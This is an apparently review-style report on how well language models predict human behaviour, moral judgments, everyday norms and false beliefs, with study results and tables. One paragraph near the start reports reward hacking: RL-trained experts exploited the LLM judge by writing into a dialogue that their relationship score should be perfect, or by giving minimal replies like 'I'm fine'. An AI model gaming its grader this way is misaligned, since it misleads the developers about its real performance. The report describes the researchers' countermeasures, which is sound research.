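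The team trained Qwen3 base models on this collection and measured how well they predicted what people wrote in held-out examples. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 7.35 at 0.6 billion parameters, 5.28 at 4 billion and 4.95 at 8 billion. Without this training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had slightly higher perplexity than the 4-billion one (12.54 versus 12.00). Larger models consistently predicted better only after training on text about human behaviour.

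*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that simulators should be built from base models because they keep the variety that post-training removes. But Zhou and colleagues got similar perplexity when they started from post-trained Qwen3 models, so further training on human behaviour may undo much of the damage.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of 23 tasks, and trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the experts' best answers. This model scored 64.6 on average, compared with 26.9 for the base model, 41.1 for the model trained only on the collected interactions, and 48.3 for Qwen3's ordinary post-trained version. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the much larger commercial models in the comparison, scored 65.5. The small model did best on conversation and social skills and was weaker on tests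 of reasoning about beliefs.

The language model that judged many of these tasks had also supplied the rewards during training, and some of the experts learned to exploit this judge. In one social task, the model wrote into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. In another, its replies degenerated into ones such as "I'm fine", which gave the judge little to mark wrong. Zhou and colleagues added penalties and changed the scoring to prevent this, but the final results may still partly reflect the judge's biases.

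Comparing models directly with human data avoids this problem. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested two ways of training on people's replies. Training a model to imitate the replies brought their length and variety closer to human levels. Training it to prefer a human reply over its own had smaller and less consistent effects. The second method rewards human replies without teaching the model how common each kind is, so it can still narrow the distribution of the model's replies.

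SimBench's published results stop at models from spring 2025, but a similar problem appears in much newer models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour, with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and other frontier models. Each model simulated 4,277 participants in 15 studies that Chiron had not trained on. Chiron's average error on the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. Its answers also had a more realistic spread, and it exaggerated the experiments' effects less. The frontier models had to answer as individual participants, so asking them for percentages instead might reduce their errors.

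## Moral judgments: agreeing with people and predicting them

Developers use post-training partly to shape how an assistant answers moral questions, so the assistant's own answers may be a poor guide to how it would predict people's answers. The main scaling study of moral judgment measured only models' own answers. In other studies, models predict people's judgments. These predictions are accurate for averages in the United States but much less accurate for differences between countries.

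### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid a crash and will hit one of two groups. The groups can differ in age, gender, social status, fitness, species (humans or pets) and number. The dilemmas also differ in who is crossing legally, who is a passenger or a pedestrian, and whether the car has to swerve.

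Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 10,000 such dilemmas each. Some configurations differed only in whether extended reasoning was on or off. Nearly all were post-trained, because base models often gave unusable replies.

The analysis reduces each model's choices to nine numbers, called average marginal component effects. Each number is the change in a group's chance of survival when one factor changes, averaged over all combinations of the others. For example, if young groups survive in 75% of the choices and elderly groups in 25%, the effect of age is 0.5, which is about the human figure. The distance between a model and people is then

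D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

where m stands for the model's effects and h for the human averages. Across the 75 configurations, D was proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters.

With that exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters has a 21% smaller distance, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as many parameters. On Takemoto's fitted line, the distance falls from about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.7 at 1,000 billion.

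If a model flipped a coin in every dilemma, all nine of its effects would be zero. Its distance from people would be roughly 1.1 to 1.2, based on the rounded human averages in an earlier paper, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025). The fitted line reaches that level somewhere between 5 and 11 billion parameters, so the smallest models were typically further from people than a coin-flipping model would be. Some had preferences opposite to most people's. For instance, two small Llama models slightly favoured pets over humans.

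### How much of the trend is due to size

Size accounts for half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50). Even after allowing for differences between model families, a typical model lies about 24% above or 20% below the line, so the scatter is as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. A logarithmic curve fits almost as well as the power law (R² = 0.47).

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts, so Takemoto used estimates for their models from a paper on detecting errors in clinical notes. The earlier study avoided this problem by testing the effect of size only on open models. It found the same trend, but weaker (a rank correlation of −0.54, compared with −0.73 in the later study).

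Extended reasoning also brought models, mostly small ones, closer to people. Takemoto's coefficients imply that it cuts the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and makes no difference around 500 billion. Release date made no difference once the analysis included size, although 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Individual updates could matter a great deal. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's distance from people doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1.

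Prompt wording may also affect the results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could shift when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. A model that favours whichever option comes first will have effects closer to zero, whatever its moral views. Part of the scaling trend could therefore come from larger models responding more to the dilemma and less to its format. Takemoto used one prompt format throughout, so the study can't distinguish this from a change in moral views.

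### Knowing what people favour without favouring it

Both Moral Machine studies measure agreement with people, because the model chooses between the two cases itself instead of predicting which one most people chose. The difference between agreement and prediction matters for some of the Claude models in the earlier study. The table shows five of the nine effects.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
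|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| High over low social status | 0.3 | – | −0.3 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

People tended to save the executive over the homeless person and the athlete over the overweight person, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus did the reverse. Both models had a distance of 1.2 from people's choices, about the same as choosing by coin flip. More than half of the squared distance comes from status and fitness. Without those two factors, the distance would be about 0.8, close to that of the GPT-4 models, which had some of the lowest distances in the study.

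Such a model might be able to predict that people favour the fit and the successful, even if its own answers do not favour them. The study did not test the models on what most people chose, so it gives no evidence either way about whether they could predict it.

GPT-4's scores show another way agreement can mislead. The effects in its judgments mostly go in the same direction as in people's but are much stronger. The human averages are moderate partly because people disagree, so a model that always picked the majority's answer would overshoot them and get a lower agreement score.

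*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90% of the time, but predicted that people would report the crime only about half the time. For example, when the witness's best friend had committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that loyalty stops people from doing so.

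The predictions also varied with the relationship much more than the models' own decisions did. Judging by its decisions alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that a model predicted nearly everyone would turn in their family. The accuracy of the predictions is less clear. They correlated well with four annotators' answers on 80 cases, but the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

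People can also mistake a prediction for moral advice. Researchers trained the Delphi model on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowdworkers in the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the criticism that the researchers presented Delphi as a source of moral judgment, when it could only represent what those workers had said.

### Predicting everyday norms

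In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate people's average rating of how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 questions. The human ratings came from 555 Americans, who used a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each question.

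GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and explained 89% of the variation between questions. Even a perfect forecaster would have missed by about a quarter of a point, because averages of 40 ratings are uncertain. All 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the average than GPT-4.5's estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer to the average than at least 98% of participants.

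This comparison favours the models, because the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks swearing in a bar is fine would count as inaccurate even if they knew that others mind. A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six language models still clearly beat the average person. People often guessed that a behaviour was completely right or completely wrong, even when asked for an average.

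But people made different mistakes from one another, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging several models' estimates helped little, because the models made similar mistakes. In an example from Strimling and colleagues, people rated reading in church 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated too low. Combining people's estimates with models' worked better than using either alone.

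We can learn little about scale from these results because the companies do not publish the models' sizes. GPT-5 ranked the behaviours slightly better than the older GPT-4.5, explaining 91% of the variation, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points.

### Published scenarios and new wording

Much of the interest in using models this way goes back to a 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. This measured agreement, although the 16 example scenarios in the prompt may have encouraged the model to continue the human pattern.

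The scenarios were public, so the model might have seen them in training. Dillion and colleagues checked for memorised items and concluded that memory did not explain the result. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested the same possibility differently. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They collected new ratings from 374 Americans, on a scale from −4 to 4.

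| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

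The original correlations are less impressive than they look because people rated all 30 original scenarios as clearly good or clearly bad, with averages near 3 or −3. A predictor that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would have reached a correlation of 0.99. The reworded scenarios are a harder test because most of their averages lie near the middle of the scale, where small errors change the ranking. Even so, the mistakes in the table are plain misreadings. Schröder and colleagues tested only older or smaller models, and stronger ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

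### Differences between societies

A model can predict American norms without knowing how they differ from norms elsewhere. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models know these differences. They used 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for each society's average rating.

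When the models' estimates were compared with the real averages across societies, the correlation for a scenario averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Correcting for noise raised this to at most 0.40. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5. The models were better at telling which societies object to kissing and flirting than at ranking societies on ordinary behaviours such as talking. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when asked in Arabic.

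The models' estimates also differed less between societies than the real averages did, varying only 0.43 to 0.49 times as much. This is a less serious problem than the low correlations, and not necessarily a fault, because estimates based on little information about individual societies should stay close to the overall average. With a correlation of 0.3, squared error is lowest when the estimates vary 0.3 times as much as the real averages, so the models arguably made the differences too large.

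Most of the people surveyed were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness using different data, a survey of the moral values of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models were more accurate about Western societies. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Canada care about moral values, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Asking in local languages did not remove the problem. The main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the study by Eriksson and colleagues is better evidence about recent models.

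### From the average to one person

An average can hide disagreement on the questions where a prediction would be most useful. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real-life dilemmas with people's and found that the match got significantly worse as people disagreed more. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to some questions about politics and moral philosophy on which people differ.

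A model that matched the human average exactly might still be wrong about everyone. Suppose half of all people always save the younger group in the Moral Machine and the other half ignore age. The effect of age is then 1 for the first half, 0 for the second and 0.5 on average. A model with an effect of 0.5 has a distance of zero from the human average on this factor, but 0.5 from every person.

The everyday norms show the same problem in real data. Each of the 555 participants differed from the group's average ratings by more than 0.68 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the group's ratings would have missed every participant by more than that. GPT-4.5's error in predicting the group's ratings was smaller than the error a perfect prediction of them would have made for any one participant.

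A model that knows nothing about a person can also predict their choices better than another person's choices do, if it always picks the more popular option. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

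## False-belief tests and model size

Predicting a survey answer or a moral judgment requires knowledge of what people are like, but predicting what someone will do next often requires knowledge of what that person has seen. For example, if an AI assistant finds that a meeting has moved, it has to work out whether the person it works for has already read the email about it. False-belief tasks test this ability, and since 2023 researchers have given them to language models of many sizes.

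### One story in two versions

In one story from these tests, David and Marta bring home wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. In the false-belief version, Marta moves the wine to the fridge while David is out getting snacks, so he should look in the garage when he comes home and wants it. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so he should look for it in the fridge when he returns.

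The wine ends up in the fridge both times, so a reader who just reports where it is will get the false-belief version wrong. Young children often make this mistake. In the early 1980s, Wimmer and Perner told children a similar story about a boy and some chocolate. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds (recounted in Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, 2026).

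Researchers score language models in two ways. One is to have the model complete a sentence such as "David will look for the wine in the" and check the word it writes. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

log odds = log₂(P(garage) / P(fridge))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 40% and "fridge" 10%, the log odds are 2. A positive number means the model favours the old place, which is correct in the false-belief version, and a negative number means it favours the new one.

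Log odds can show an effect that doesn't appear in written answers. Suppose that a model's log odds for the garage are 3 when David does not see the move and 1 when he does. The model names the garage both times, so it gets half the answers right, the same as a model whose predictions don't depend on what David saw. But its log odds are lower when David sees the move, so his knowledge affects the prediction, though too weakly to change the answer. Researchers call a model sensitive to a character's knowledge if its log odds are reliably lower in true-belief stories.

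### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) made the test well known in AI research. The study used 40 new stories, written by assistants who did not know its hypothesis. Half were like the wine story. In the other half, someone finds a mislabeled container, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model has to predict what that person believes is inside.

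Models from before 2020 solved almost none of the false-belief tasks. Three successive versions of GPT-3, released between 2020 and 2022, solved about 40%, 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the published version of the study, revised the stories and added true-belief controls, such as one where the character sees the object being moved. The models scored much lower than they had in the earlier version.

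| Model | Original test | Revised stories | Revised stories with true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | – | 75% |

To solve a task in the last column, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly across eight versions of the story. If its errors were independent, a model that got 90% of prompts right would solve only 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve 72%. The two models' accuracy on individual prompts may therefore differ by much less than their task scores of 20% and 75%. Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is also hard to interpret, because studies of children usually score answers more leniently.

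The evidence on size is mixed. Every model with up to 6.7 billion parameters failed all the tasks in the revised test. But scores on the original test rose from 40% to 90% across three versions of GPT-3 that all had an estimated 175 billion parameters, so the improvement must have come from something other than size, most likely training.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found much higher scores. People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 all answered nearly every false-belief question correctly. However, the study's true-belief control was easier in one respect. The second character moved a different object, so the first character's object stayed where the first character had left it. A model could pass both versions by always naming that place. In Kosinski's controls, that rule fails when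 the character sees the move. This difference may partly explain why GPT-3.5 did so well in this study but solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks.

Another test in the same study, on faux pas, shows how a fixed bias can produce an excellent score. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that some curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The model is then asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. LLaMA2 scored higher than people on this test, with a perfect score in all but one run, but the right answer was "no" in every story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories, including some that implied the speaker did know. LLaMA2's answers to these were no different from its answers to stories with no hint either way.

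GPT-4 scored below people on the original faux pas test because it usually replied that it could not tell from the story whether the speaker knew what made the remark offensive. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time. Its low score came from caution about committing to an answer, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have underestimated the model.

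### Forty-one open models

These early studies tested only a few models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with published sizes, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. They took their stories and human answers from a 2023 study that tested a single GPT-3 model.

The test used 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used a verb like "thinks" or described an action such as looking for the object, and the order in which the passage mentioned the two places. If the order were fixed, a model might score well by always naming the place mentioned last. Each of 613 people read one passage and completed its last sentence.

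Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored up to 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. They did about as well as the GPT-3 model from 2022, which had an estimated 175 billion parameters.

Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect once the analysis included size. Asking the instruction-tuned models a direct question, instead of having them complete a sentence, raised their average accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and did not help the best ones.

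The trend of 8 points per tenfold increase in size is an average over many models, so it does not show that adding parameters to the best model would keep improving it. If the trend did hold for that model, one ten times its size would be about as accurate as people. But Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with 70 or 72 billion parameters, and the best of them scored 73.4%.

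The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning behind this kind of test. A model's probabilities reflect patterns in text. If they predict people's answers so well that knowing whether the character saw the move doesn't improve the prediction, exposure to language could in principle be enough to explain how people do the task. If knowing this does improve the prediction, people seem to be using something the model didn't learn from text.

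Information about whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for every model. The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages, and larger models generally explained more. Even a perfect predictor would explain well under 100%, because only about three people read each passage. If people were 83% accurate on every passage, chance alone would cause roughly 30% of the variation in how often they named the old place. A perfect predictor could then explain only about 70%, which is still far more than the best model explained.

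These results come from open models released between 2023 and early 2025, most of them small. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because too little is known about their training, and say these models might well do better.

### Worse when the character knows

Averaging scores across the false-belief and true-belief versions of a story can hide large differences between them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief passages harder, but only slightly.

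A test with only false-belief stories would miss this problem. Suppose that two models get these scores:

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A scores higher than model B on false-belief stories, but what the character saw hardly affects its answers. It names the old place 95% of the time when the character missed the move and 90% of the time when the character watched it, while model B's rates are 80% and 20%. When a test has equal numbers of both kinds of story, a model that always names the old place averages 50%, and so does one that always names the new place. An average above 50% therefore shows that a model can tell the two versions apart to some extent.

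The OLMo 2 models show both effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested four sizes after the main stage of pretraining and compared passages ending in "thinks the wine is in the" with passages ending in "goes to get the wine from the".

| Correct answers | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
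| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average rises with each increase in size, so the larger models were better at telling the versions apart. They were also much more likely to name the old place whatever the character had seen, especially after "thinks". The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief passages with "thinks" right, but only 19% of the matching true-belief passages. A test without true-belief stories would have made the model look close to mastery.

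This bias would matter in practice, because people are usually right about where their things are. If nine in ten stories involved true beliefs, the 32-billion-parameter model would be right 59% of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model 71% of the time, even though the smaller model hardly distinguishes the two versions. An assistant with the larger model's bias would often treat the person it works for as mistaken or uninformed, and might explain things that person had seen happen.

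Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the bias comes from how people use the word "think". If someone says that David thinks the wine is in the fridge, rather than that he knows it is, a listener may suspect that David is wrong. A model trained on text could learn to associate "think" with mistaken beliefs. Trott and colleagues found the same effect in people, who named the old place more often after "thinks". The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models, so patterns in language could explain it, even though they did not fully explain how people respond to what a character has seen.

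To test the explanation more directly, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They measured how its activity differed between matched passages with "thinks" and "goes to get", then added this difference while the model read "goes to get" passages. Accuracy rose on false-belief passages and fell on true-belief ones, as it would if the passages had contained "thinks". Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the wording itself pushes at least this model towards the old place.

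Instruction tuning made the models somewhat better at false-belief passages that do not use the word "thinks", while further training for reasoning strengthened the effect of the wording. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models are reliable on other theory-of-mind tests and how much altered or leaked test items affect scores.

### How the ability develops during training

Developers of some open models publish copies saved at many points in training, which let researchers see when an ability appears. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used such copies to compare OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older model family trained on far less text.

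Size helped only when the model had also been trained on enough text. The Pythia models had up to 12 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, and they stayed near chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and also stayed near chance. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, clearly improved, and they did so late in training. The analysis by Trott and colleagues estimated separate effects for size and amount of text, so it could not have shown that the effect of each depends on the other.

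Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Even 25 billion tokens is far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, so children must learn the false-belief task in a different way, or from much more than words.

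Near the end of the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining, its accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks" rose suddenly, and at about the same time its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell. A general shift towards naming the old place would produce both changes, so the rise may not show that the model had become better at tracking what David knew.

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the model could keep track of the basic facts of a story. It learned to say where the object was at the start and at the end before it learned to do the false-belief task, as one would expect if the harder ability builds on the easier one. But when asked who had put the object in its first place, it tended to name the person who moved it later, which in the wine story would mean naming Marta instead of David.

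The model also made mistakes about what Marta believed. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. Yet when the last sentence said what she "thinks", the model tended to favour the garage, and it was more likely to do so when David had not seen the move. A model that had inferred David's belief from who saw what should easily have inferred Marta's too. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than one general ability to reason about beliefs.

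### Games that require predicting an opponent

A model can answer questions about a character's beliefs without using such beliefs to decide what to do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two games to test whether 251 people and several newer models could use others' beliefs to make decisions.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that learned from the player's choices and accounted for the player's attempts to predict it. To do well, the player had to consider how each choice would affect the program's next one.

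| Player | Average payoff per round | When told to predict the employer's move first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 matched them only when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. Otherwise it shirked in about 95% of rounds, which is easy for an opponent to exploit.

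The extra instruction probably helped partly by making players less predictable, since those who changed their choice more often tended to earn more. Better prediction doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were right less often than a coin flip would be.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. The simplest program did not model the player's beliefs. GPT-5 beat people's scores at every depth. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. DeepSeek scored below people overall, with the largest gap against the most sophisticated program.

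These newer results suggest that the scores of the strongest open models in the false-belief studies understate what language models can do. They are weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's parameter count and GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. The opponents in the games were programs with fixed rules, although the researchers told the human players they were facing another person. The games therefore did not test whether GPT-5 could predict a human opponent, who might get bored, bluff or change strategy for no clear reason.

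## Brittleness and contamination in theory-of-mind tests, and the replies

Language models' training data contains many false-belief stories, so a model might recognise the kind of story and give the usual answer without working out what the character believes. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail so that the right answer is reversed, then checking whether the model's answer changes too.

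### Small changes to familiar stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" so that the label should no longer mislead the person who finds it. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. In others the person can't read, or has heard from a trusted friend what the bag contains. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones. Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind.

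Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) stress-tested models on social reasoning in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* and reached a similar conclusion. Clever Hans was a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. He stopped at the right number because the people watching relaxed when he reached it. On this view, models also rely on cues that usually accompany the right answer, and fail when those cues don't accompany it.

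But a wrong answer to an altered story doesn't show which step of the reasoning failed. To predict what someone thinks is in a transparent bag, a model has to infer that the person can see through it, will recognise what they see, and will trust what they see over the label. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the stories a little at a time to find which step caused the errors. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. When the story stated such facts explicitly, many of the errors disappeared, as Keller and Eisenmann recount.

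This reply changes the explanation for the models' failures more than the practical consequences. The models may have been able to reason about beliefs once they knew what a person had noticed, but an assistant that can't tell what a person has noticed will still mispredict that person.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

The models that Ullman tested answered immediately, but many newer ones work through a problem in writing first. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model several standard psychological tests. They ran Claude with and without reasoning. They also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because his originals were public and newer models might have trained on them.

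On the standard tests, GPT-5 correctly answered every question about simple false beliefs, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and stories involving lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. Its only error, a partial one, was on a test with several layers of nested thoughts. Most of these tests were too easy to show much benefit from reasoning, since Claude did almost as well without it.

The altered stories separated the models more clearly. On each question, a model earned full marks if its answer and explanation were both right, and half marks if its explanation came close or it corrected itself when asked why.

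| What changes in the story | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled box is see-through | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The person can't read the sign | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| A friend has said what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The person wrote the false label | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| The moved object is visible in an aquarium | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The moved object is on top of a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% |
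| Someone phones to say they will move the object | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only two questions, so small differences between models mean little. But reasoning raised Claude's average from 50% to 71%, and with reasoning Claude solved the task based directly on Ullman's transparent-bag test.

One of Claude's mistakes suggests that reasoning helps the model use knowledge it already has. In the story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "shoes", and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer and pointed out that Jake had just packed the toys himself.

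De Haan and colleagues therefore think that reasoning makes models more reliable at reaching answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new ability. They suggest testing this by giving base models and reasoning models many attempts at each story. A model that solves a story on half of its attempts without reasoning would solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5^10). If the base models caught up with the reasoning models, the benefit of reasoning would be reliability. They didn't run this comparison, and Claude with its reasoning turned off is still a post-trained model, not a base model, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

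All the models did badly on the two stories in which the moved object is in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there when he comes in. Every model chose the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change seems trivial only to someone who can picture the room.

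These failures are weaker evidence than the transparent bag result. Readers are told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, but not that he has looked around since. A person coming back for the flower might well turn to the chest first. The study reports no human answers to the new stories, so we don't know how many people would give the intended answer. Still, Claude's written reasoning labeled the story a "classic false belief task" without addressing whether Adu could see the flower, which is the kind of mistake Ullman had warned about.

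More reasoning can also strengthen a model's tendency to give the false-belief answer. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from an earlier study that tested OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 on reworded moved-object stories at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
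| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

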